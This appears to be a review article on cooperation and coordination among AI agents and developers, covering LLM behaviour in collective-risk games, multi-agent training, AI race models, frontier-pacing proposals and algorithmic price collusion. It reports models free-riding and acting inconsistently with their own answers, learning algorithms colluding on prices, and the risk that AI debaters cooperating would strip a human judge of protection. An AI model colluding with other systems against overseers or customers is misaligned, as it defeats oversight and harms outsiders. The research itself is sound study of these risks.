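In 1,000 games with scripted partners, every model gave something in every game. The models played perfectly in 186 games, and in all of these the best total was 20, the amount that most of them tended to give anyway. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what the model gave, while the risk explained at most 5%. For an agent that always played the best response, the risk would have explained half of the variation.

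Grok's contributions depended mostly on its own first move. It opened with 4 in about half of its games and 2 in the rest, before seeing what its partners did, and then usually repeated that amount.

### Right answers, unchanged play

In 150 further games, each among copies of one model, Huynh and colleagues interrupted the first player three times with questions and kept the answers out of the game. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly. Another question was whether a player ends up with more cash on average by giving an equal share in a group that succeeds or by giving nothing in a group that fails.

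When asked whether contributing nothing pays more, Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT 84%. They nearly always said that it does when the risk of disaster was 10%, and mostly said the opposite when it was 90%. Yet they contributed almost the same amount in both cases, an average of 20.1 units at 10% and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen always answered that contributing nothing pays more, which is wrong at 90%, but still contributed in nine rounds out of ten.

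The question compares two outcomes for the whole group, so a correct answer does not prove that a model can work out its own best move. At a risk of 10%, though, the better choice for the group is also the better choice for each agent. An agent that gives nothing keeps at least 36 on average, so giving more than 4 in total lowers its average payoff whatever the others do.

A very cautious agent could answer the question correctly and still contribute, because the question is about average payoffs and the prompt never told the models to maximize theirs. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may instead calculate when asked a question but act from habit when asked for a move. They recorded only answers and moves, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, a developer can't find out how a model will act in a shared danger by asking it which action has the higher average payoff.

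### What the wording changes

Several features of the original prompt could have encouraged contributions. These were the name "climate account" for the fund, the statement that the group "must" reach the target, the description of the game as a collective-risk social dilemma, and two hints at an equal split. Huynh and colleagues changed these features in turn.

Removing the hints did not lower any model's average contribution. Qwen's agents gave almost twice as much without the hints and reached the target in every game, but their expected payoff fell by half because they gave far too much. Some models seem to have used the hints to decide how much to give, not whether to give.

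A neutral version of the prompt did not mention the climate, the disaster or the name of the game, and did not use the word "must". Another version also told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The next table shows average contributions under both versions.

| Model | Neutral wording, no risk | Own payoff stated, no risk | Own payoff stated, 10% | Own payoff stated, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
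| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording made little difference. Stating the goal ended nearly all of Claude's and Gemini's contributions at zero risk, so much of their apparent generosity in that condition may have come from not being told the goal. But only GPT gave little at 10% risk and a full share at 90%. Even GPT's low contributions at 10% risk were wasted, because its groups never reached the target at that level. Each agent could expect to keep about 29 units, compared with 36 if nobody had given anything.

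A model might also recognise a famous experiment and repeat what it learned about it in training. Removing the game's name only partly tests for this, because the neutral prompt kept the original numbers (six players, 40 units, ten rounds and a target of 120), which a model could recognise. A stricter test would change the numbers so that an equal share was no longer 2 per round. The flat response to risk is evidence against simple copying of the human results, since people's success depended strongly on the risk.

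Two further rewordings of the prompt left average contributions almost unchanged for every model except Grok, which gave about 21 units instead of 35 under one of them. Failures varied more with the wording. The share of Qwen agents that gave nothing in the last round ranged from 41% to 100% across the prompts. Testing with a single prompt can therefore show roughly how much most of these models tend to contribute, but it is a poor guide to how often their groups will fail.

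### One missing payment

Testing a model only with copies of itself can hide how fragile its success is. Gemini reached the target in every such game by giving exactly 2 in each round. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of six Gemini players with Qwen, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

In these failures, everyone gives 2 in each of the first nine rounds, which brings the fund to 108. In the last round the five Gemini players add 10 in total and Qwen adds nothing, so the fund ends at 118, 2 short of the target. When the fund stood at 108 before the last round, Qwen gave nothing 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1% of the time. If the risk of catastrophe is 90%, by keeping 2 units Qwen cuts its own expected payoff from 20 to 2.2 and each Gemini player's from 20 to 2.

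Groups of five Claude players and one Qwen player succeeded in all 30 games, because Claude tends to give slightly more than an equal share. A total above 120 is not an equilibrium, but a group that aimed for 122 would still reach 120 if one player missed a payment of 2, and the extra would cost each player only a third of a unit. The equilibrium at exactly 120 is efficient only if every player can rely on all the others until the end.

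A single Grok player could keep a group with five Qwen players from failing, and such groups succeeded in 25 of 30 games. Other models free-rode on Grok's contributions. In groups with five Grok players, GPT gave only 10.5 units, Gemini 14.6 and Claude 16.1. Gemini and Claude mostly stopped giving once the fund had reached the target, while GPT gave less from the start.

### Which models spread

Fixed models don't learn from a game, but the people who use them might switch to whichever model earns more. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from the mixed groups to calculate what would happen if agents gradually copied the more successful models.

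Which model earns more depends on the size of the population. In the ten games with five Gemini players and one Qwen player at a risk of 90%, Qwen's expected payoff averaged 9.5 and Gemini's 9.2. If these six are the whole population, Qwen looks like the better model, although each player in an all-Gemini group would have expected 20. In a population of 30 with one Qwen player, a Gemini player has a 5 in 29 chance of being grouped with Qwen, so Gemini's average payoff is about 18, nearly twice Qwen's.

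In populations of six, copying favoured Qwen more than any other model. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random. In populations of 30, Gemini took over almost completely at risks of 50% and 90%, while Qwen still did best at 10%. These results depend on which models compete, and removing one can change the winner.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for a 20-round game. In each round, a contributor gives up 1, and every member gets 2 if at least half contribute. Each model first described a strategy in words, either for a selfish user or for one who cares about the group, and then turned it into a program, so simulating groups of up to 256 agents took little compute. When simulated users copied the more successful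 combinations of model and attitude, larger groups ended up with mostly selfish strategies and low total payoffs. The same happened in a public goods game and in a game about a shared resource.

Santos and Pacheco probably identified part of the reason. With these payoffs, contributing raises a member's expected payoff for the round only if the contribution has more than a 50% chance of being decisive. If the other members contribute independently, this chance is at most 44% in a group of four and about 10% in a group of 64. A small group is only slightly below the 50% threshold, and its members may be able to make up the difference by responding to how many contributed in the previous round.

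### Shared resources, races and free riders

Piatti and colleagues published GovSim in 2024, before any of these models existed. It is a simulation in which language models harvest a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out the rules. The lake holds up to 100 units, and whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5, it collapses. The original version also let the agents negotiate between rounds.

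Five agents can each take 10 units per harvest forever. If each takes 12 instead, the stock falls to 80, then 40, and the third harvest empties the lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term consequences of what they took.

Newer models can still fail for other reasons. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managing a fishery could write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. In one scenario, fishing alone could not support all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the others by removing a member, but almost never passed them.

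Better reasoning doesn't reliably lead to more cooperation either. In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became free riders in public goods games. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, compare this result with a 2026 study in which reasoning models followed their incentives more closely than ordinary chat models did. They suggest that reasoning makes a model more likely to do whatever the stated payoffs reward, which in a public goods game is usually free-riding.

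If they are right, a reasoning model might contribute more reliably in a collective-risk dilemma when the risk is high, because contributing can then be in its own interest. Huynh and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since the two models that wasted the most, Qwen and Grok, were the versions without extended reasoning. But these models differ from the others in many other ways, and none of these studies compared one model with and without reasoning in the same disaster game. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites evidence that capable models can fail to coordinate even when coordinating requires no sacrifice.

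Downes and colleagues also argue, more generally, that a language model may reproduce a familiar story about cooperation instead of responding to the payoffs, because it learns by predicting text and gains or loses nothing from the events it describes. In their pilot study, 540 agents drew supplies from a store they were supposed to share. Some agents had running costs and needed to take an average of at least 13.75 units per period to survive. Depending on the model, between 22% and 32% of these agents took too little and went bankrupt.

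The agents' restraint helped nobody, because a design error meant that the store could never run out and no agent's choices affected another's. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot therefore contained no dilemma and can't test whether the agents would free-ride. The restraint does fit the idea that the agents were following the story in the prompt. Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk games support the same idea for most of their models, but GPT changed its behaviour once it was told its goal, which shows that a model can also respond to the payoffs.

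Models can also miscalculate. Huynh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Pham and colleagues, *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which models took part in a simulated race to develop AI. Pham and colleagues first tested whether the models remembered the rules, kept track of the state of the race and could calculate payoffs. They found that a model could recall the rules and still be poor at working out the average payoff of each option. The models' behaviour was also more extreme and less varied than people's.

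### Training a team on one reward

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists, who share files and exchange messages. All the copies use the same weights and differ only in their instructions and what they have seen so far.

The training works as follows.

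1. The team attempts a task, such as writing a chess program or betting on sports, within a time limit.
2. The trainer adds up the rewards of all the agents to get a single score for the team.
3. The trainer compares this score with those of other attempts at the same task, normally 16 in all.
4. If the score is above average, the update makes everything that every agent in the team wrote more likely in future. If it is below average, the update makes all of it less likely.

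An agent can't gain at its team's expense under this rule, because it has no reward of its own. But an idle member of a successful team gets the same reinforcement as the member who did the work. Training lasted 200 steps and covered 147 kinds of task. At ten points during training, Zarov and colleagues tested a copy of the model in social dilemmas that were not part of the training.

In the public goods game, agents contributed about half their endowment after 50 training steps and 81% after 100. Contributions then fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to 50–53% in the last three tests. The agents always started generously, but the share of games in which nobody contributed in the final round rose from 23% at step 100 to 71% from step 150 onwards. When the agents could punish each other, they contributed 94–97% at every stage of training.

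In a standard public goods game, an agent that gives nothing in the last round raises its own payoff, and people's contributions also tend to decline over the rounds. But when Qwen gave nothing in the last round of the collective-risk dilemma, it usually made the group miss the target.

Punishment kept contributions high even in the model versions that otherwise contributed least, so training had not made the agents generally unable or unwilling to cooperate. The cause of the decline is less clear. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same tasks with single agents, so the shared reward may not be responsible. They also describe only one training run, and another might have peaked at a different time or not at all. The weights didn't change during the tests, so the results don't show agents learning from playing the game that free-riding benefits them.

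The stag hunt shows more clearly how the agents' reasoning changed. The hunt succeeded only if at least six of the eight agents chose the stag, while an agent that chose the hare was guaranteed a payoff of 4. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents increasingly mentioned that the hare was safe and the other agents were unpredictable, but they did not talk more about their own interests.

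If each agent had independently chosen the stag 56% of the time, the hunt would have succeeded in only 24% of rounds. It succeeded in 49%, so the choices of agents in the same group were far from independent. This pattern would arise if a failed first hunt discouraged agents from trying again, and two of the agents that Zarov and colleagues quote reasoned this way.

The caution may come from the risk-averse training objective that Zarov and colleagues used for some tasks, such as trading, to keep the agents from losing all their money. They did not test this connection. As explained in the section on attitudes to risk, caution about partners makes cooperation in a stag hunt harder.

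In a shared fishery, the agents asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed. But the instructions gave the quota, so the agents didn't have to do the calculation that many models had failed at in GovSim.

Another game split eight agents into two teams. The agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, use them against the other team, or put them into a pool that benefited all eight. Spending against the other team fell from 56% of all tokens to about 10% by the end of training, but the agents never put more than 1% into the common pool.

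In the game closest to a shared disaster, a crew of eight was in a diving vessel without enough air for all of them. If two left, they would almost certainly die but the other six would survive. Otherwise, everyone would die. This is a form of chicken. In all 270 games up to step 190, enough agents left in time. At step 200, the crew ran out of air in two of 30 games. In both, the crew knew that two had to leave and drew lots to choose them, but most of those chosen declined and nobody else volunteered. Two failures are too few to establish a trend.

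## What the results say about coordination among AI systems

The agents in the diving vessel were copies of one model trained on a shared reward. Many deployed agents will instead meet agents working for somebody else. Companies and states, meanwhile, decide how fast to build the next model. These three kinds of player differ in their goals, how much they can observe of each other and whether they learn from experience, so a result that holds for one may not hold for another.

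### Agents that work for different owners

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an apartment building with solar panels and batteries. Each tenant has an AI system that must meet the tenant's needs without draining the common battery. Most of the conditions that helped simulated learners cooperate would hold here. The same agents deal with each other every day, meters can record how much each one draws, and everyone can find out how much the battery holds. An empty battery is also a mild disaster that can happen often enough for the agents to learn from it.

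Stock trading is less favourable to cooperation. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major role. Such programs also interact daily, but mostly anonymously. Nobody can predict how much selling will start a crash, and crashes are too rare for a program to learn much from them.

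It is harder to say whether deployed agents have long horizons. In the collapse model, two agents needed a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep cooperating. If a language model's training rewarded it only for finishing tasks, losses after a task ended never lowered its reward. As far as that training goes, its discount factor for later events is zero. An owner who cares about those events can say so in the instructions, but cooperation then depends on how well the model follows them.

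Whether contact counts as repeated depends on who counts as the same player. An agent that runs for only an hour has no reputation to protect, though its owner and the company that trained it do. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network, so that third parties can punish it. In the model, as conditions gradually worsened, the largest group able to sustain cooperation went abruptly from everyone to no one, so an operator who saw agents cooperating would not know how close they were to stopping.

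### People who let an agent play for them

Two experiments with the ten-round collective-risk dilemma tested what happens when people hand their decisions to simple programs. Fernández Domingos and colleagues used groups of six, a target of 120 units and a risk of 90%. In one condition, each participant chose one of five ready-made agents. Three gave a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4 units), one gave only when the others had given no more than a fair share in the previous round, and one gave only when they had given at least that much. In another condition, participants set their agent's opening move, a threshold, and how much it would give when the others' contributions were above, at or below that threshold. Participants could not change their agents during the game.

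*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) used online groups of four, a target of 80 and a risk of 50%.

| Risk | Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | People | 8 of 12 |
| 90% | Agents that people chose | 13 of 15 |
| 90% | Agents that people configured | 7 of 8 |
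| 90% | Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |
| 50% | People | 37 of 44 |
| 50% | Agents that people configured | 42 of 71 |

Delegation seems to help in the first experiment and to hurt in the second. In the first, 20 of 23 delegating groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 other groups. This is thin evidence of a benefit, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six if delegation made no difference. The harm in the second experiment is clearer, but it came mainly from groups that could choose among five amounts per round (0 to 4). With three amounts, delegating groups succeeded about as often as the others.

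In the second experiment, delegating groups with five amounts to choose from collected close to 80 units on average, but the totals varied so much that around half of the groups fell short. Selfishness does not explain why delegating groups failed. People who play for themselves can see in the eighth round that the fund is behind and add what is missing. An agent can do this only if its owner thought of it beforehand. Participants could program one switch of strategy, to take effect when the fund reached a chosen level, but this evidently wasn't enough.

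The same rigidity may have an advantage. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device, because its owner can't react in anger to someone else's low contribution. In Terrucha and colleagues' experiment, groups played a surprise second game, and owners could reprogram their agents before it. Owners whose groups had failed raised their contributions much more than those whose groups had succeeded. Among people who played for themselves, groups that had failed tended to collect less the second time, but there were only seven such groups. A 2024 model, *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, also favours delegation in the long run.

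People's trust in the agents is a separate problem. In the mixed groups, 12 of the 15 people whose groups failed believed that the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, reports that most people who had delegated would rather play for themselves next time.

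All these agents followed a few fixed rules that their owners could understand. A language model has tendencies of its own, such as giving the same amount at every level of risk, and its owner may not know about them.

### Copies of one model

Many owners may use the same model, which would make their agents' choices correlated. Whether this helps depends on how many contributions the group needs. Suppose six agents each contribute 90% of the time. The table compares agents that decide independently with copies that always make the same choice.

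| Contributions needed | Failures if the agents decide independently | Failures if all six choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a million | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6 | 47% | 10% |

Correlated behavior among agents helps when everyone must contribute, but does harm when the group relies on some members making up for others. Most safety engineering relies on that kind of backup. Qwen's groups failed because their members shared the habit of giving nothing in the last round. A developer can fix or introduce such a habit in every copy with one update.

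An agent that knows it is facing a copy also has a new reason to cooperate. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma in which contributing costs 10 and saves each agent 8. If an agent's choice is evidence of what the copy will choose, it can compare −44 (both contribute) with −50 (both refuse). If the two make the same choice with probability s, contributing looks better when

−44s − 52(1 − s) > −50s − 42(1 − s), or s > 0.625

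Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning, but causal decision theorists reject it because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that a common kind of Q-learner behaves more like a causal agent, though other learning methods produce evidential behaviour. So copies trained the same way will not necessarily cooperate.

### Agents that can read each other's code

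Software can also be inspected in a way that people cannot. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it chooses. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when both players submit the same program and it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but this cooperation would fail if the two programs differed by a single character.

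A sturdier program, by Oesterheld, cooperates with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the nested simulations cooperates without simulating further. This takes about 100 levels on average, and each level above then copies the choice to cooperate. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for a lone defector, a program that always defects would get only 1.03 on average against it (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99).

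The game does not have to be repeated, which matters for a disaster that can happen only once. However, each program must be able to run the other accurately and verify that the code it reads is the code the other will use. Deployed agents from rival companies rarely have that kind of access to each other.

Visible commitments can also cause trouble. In a game of chicken, each player wants to be the first to rule out contributing. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this a commitment race and compares it to drivers throwing out their steering wheels. If two agents commit at the same moment, neither contributes. Transparency can prevent this by letting an agent see that the other has already committed. But it also creates the temptation to commit first, since a commitment gives no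 advantage unless the other agent can see it.

### Companies and states in a race

AI developers are organisations of people who plan, negotiate and answer to governments, so results about how Q-learners drift between equilibria apply to them only loosely. The incentives in a payoff table apply more directly, if the payoffs are right.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and a team that takes fewer precautions is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams, from 0 to 1. When e = 1, losing to a team that wins safely is as bad as a disaster.

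The teams can differ in skill and choose any level of care. The incentives are easier to see with two equally skilled teams that each either take full care or rush. The winner causes a disaster with probability p if it rushed, and causes none if it took full care. If only one team rushes, it wins. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

| | Team 2 is careful | Team 2 rushes |
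|---|---|---|
| Team 1 is careful | 1 − e/2 for each | (1 − p)(1 − e) for team 1, 1 − p for team 2 |
| Team 1 rushes | 1 − p for team 1, (1 − p)(1 − e) for team 2 | (1 − p)(1 − e/2) for each |

Both teams always do better if both are careful than if both rush. If p is below e/2, a team with a careful rival gains by rushing, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If p is above e/2, the race is a stag hunt. Being careful is risk-dominant only when p is above 2e/(2 + e).

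| Enmity e | Prisoner's dilemma if the risk is below | Being careful is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

As in the collective-risk dilemma, a greater danger makes the teams here more careful. They are also more careful when they care less about who wins, and less careful when there are more teams. With n teams, one gains by rushing alone if p is below e(n − 1)/n. At e = 1, that threshold is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. It rises because a careful team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

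A single optimistic team can start the race. If e = 1 and one team puts the risk at 20%, it will rush, and the other then does best to rush too, even if it is sure that the risk is 60%. In the model, the second team adds no risk by rushing, because the danger comes only from the winner. If each rushing team added a separate risk, teams would have more reason to be careful. At e = 0.5, being careful would then be the better choice at any risk above one third, whatever the rival did.

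In the full model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. One possible explanation is that a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has less to gain from any particular shortcut.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed common limits for the developers of the most advanced models. The limits would be measured partly by pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a given milestone. Kaplan, the chief science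 officer of rival developer Anthropic, offered to collaborate. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

The proposals would replace the race model's single choice between care and haste with a series of smaller choices. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a similar idea, which they call disarmament. Players give up options in turn, in steps that the others can verify. The steps must be arranged so that nobody gains by stopping halfway, which isn't always possible.

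A published limit would also tell developers where to stop, but nobody would know which level of capability is dangerous, and that kind of uncertainty caused most of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups to fail. Crossing the limit slightly would raise the danger only slightly, so a developer that considered only the danger might still gain by crossing it. The limit can work if crossing it changes what the other developers do.

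The race model gives an idea of how reliably they would have to notice a rival rushing. With e = 1 and p = 20%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A team gets 0.5 if both are careful, 0.8 if it rushes alone and 0.4 if both rush. Suppose a careful team has probability d of noticing a rival's rush in time to rush as well. Rushing then yields 0.8 − 0.4d on average, which is less than the 0.5 from both being careful if d is above 75%. Monitoring at that level would turn the race into a stag hunt. Both teams rushing would remain an equilibrium, so they would still need to trust each other at the outset.

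Loss is an incomplete measure to monitor. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Publishing the figures also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Pachocki acknowledges this in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. In terms of the race model, loss figures reveal capability, which can make a race more dangerous, while the calculation above requires information about care. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to providing that,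 by reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and verify its safety practices.

It is hard to share evidence about risk without also sharing information that helps competitors. The evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Rivals who read the published version therefore have to take much of it on trust.

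Checking can also become less common once it has worked. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models interactions between developers and users instead of between rival developers. Suppose a developer earns 10 per round from each user, safety costs it 2, and the fine for an unsafe product is 1. Over ten rounds, a developer facing users who never check averages 8 per round if it is safe and 9 if it is not. A user who checks leaves after one bad round, so an unsafe developer averages only 0.9. Safety is therefore more profitable if more than about 12% of users check. But when all products are safe, users gain nothing from the expense of checking, so they have reason to stop. Bashir and colleagues find that safe and widely used AI lasts only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally.

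The calculation for several teams suggests that the number of developers matters too. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, partly because the number of actors building it was growing fast. They said stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime. The new proposals fall short of a permanent stop. Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, thinks they would require hardly anything, and read OpenAI's statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Evolving limits could indeed become a schedule for going ahead if developers can decide for themselves when they have met the conditions.

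Nobody has measured e or p for real developers, and developers may not agree on either value. The race model also leaves out the benefits a careful developer loses by delaying, such as earlier medical advances, and what governments can do to developers who break an agreement. The model is useful for seeing which of these facts a proposal would have to change.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

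So far, cooperation has meant preventing a disaster that everyone wants to avoid. Two sellers who keep prices high are also cooperating, in the technical sense. Each gives up the chance to undercut the other, so both earn more and their customers pay higher prices.

Learning algorithms can learn to collude without being instructed to. In a well-known simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020), Q-learners set prices in a simple market and learned strategies that resembled a price-fixing agreement. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) explain how little this required in *Beyond Human Intervention*. In the basic version with two sellers, each seller chose from 15 prices and saw only the previous round's prices, so everything it learned fitted into a table of 3,375 numbers.

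Field studies have also found that prices can rise after sellers adopt such software. Grondin and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the programs had learned to collude or were better at estimating what customers would pay.

The simulated result is also fragile. Earlier studies gave all sellers the same learning settings. When Grondin and colleagues let the settings differ, the sellers rarely all earned more than they would under competition. Sellers could restore the higher earnings by agreeing on their settings or by buying the same trained algorithm from one supplier, though the US Federal Trade Commission has argued in a brief that existing rules already cover both practices. Grondin and colleagues then built agents that also learned to model the other sellers. These agents reached high prices more reliably and didn't need an agreement.

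Slow learning is another obstacle. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Grondin and colleagues' Q-learners learned to cooperate, but those that explored longest took so long that after a million rounds they had earned less in total than faster learners that never settled on the best outcome. Sellers might not have time to learn this slowly, and a group facing a real catastrophe certainly wouldn't.

Patience, repeated contact, visible actions and similar training all make it easier for agents to prevent a shared disaster, but they also make it easier for sellers to overcharge. A designer can't get the first effect without the second just by making agents more or less cooperative. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that some approaches to AI safety depend on competition between AI systems. In one, two systems debate and a human judge relies on each to expose the other's errors. If the systems learned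 to cooperate, the judge would lose that protection.

### What researchers think should be done

Researchers who work on these problems differ in what they fear most. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe and colleagues mainly want to build skills and institutions that help AI systems and people cooperate. The skills include understanding others, communicating and making credible commitments. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that these skills can be used for collusion and coercion.

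Clifton's agenda puts more weight on destructive conflict between powerful AI systems, including threats that one of them might carry out. It also covers ways to make conflict less destructive. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, a war would do 20 worth of damage to each, and both agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning. The expected value of fighting is then 40 for the first and 20 for the second. Letting a trusted simulation decide with the same odds would raise these values to 60 and 40. The difficulty is committing the loser to accept the result.

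*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The classification is useful because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Better communication might have saved the simulated groups that fell 2 units short of their target, but it would also help sellers fix prices.

All three programmes could still be needed even if developers made each AI system share human goals. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with the traveler's dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 if its own half is the worse one, or 2 if the halves are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that lowers its choice to 6 gets 10. The other then does best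 to choose 5, and this continues until both choose 0 and get 2. If the scale ran from 0 to 1,000 with the same bonuses, the agents would care almost entirely about quality, but the only equilibrium would still be the worst possible service.

### Do small games carry over?

The traveler's dilemma is a toy game, like most of the games in this research. Two or six players choose between a few actions, with payoffs set by a researcher. Barfuss and colleagues grant that much of the theory leaves out foresight, inference about others and the complexity of real environments, largely to keep the mathematics manageable. Large simulations with deep learners include more of these, but they are expensive, depend heavily on chance and are hard to interpret. Barfuss and colleagues therefore want researchers to use both, with small models helping to explain what happens in the large ones.

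Clifton adds that simple payoff tables leave out private information and long negotiations, and that AI systems may follow a messy set of rules of thumb instead of pursuing a payoff. The experiments give the second point some support, since simulated learners in the ten-round game responded to the risk roughly as theory predicts, while most language models did not.

A small game need not be realistic to refute a general claim. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that well-aligned agents must produce good outcomes together, or the claim that teams are always more careful in a more dangerous race, since adding teams can cancel the added care. A forecast that AI systems will cooperate, or that developers will race, needs evidence about those particular systems or developers. For deployed agents, a few hundred test games like those run by Huynh and colleagues can provide some of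 that evidence with little effort.
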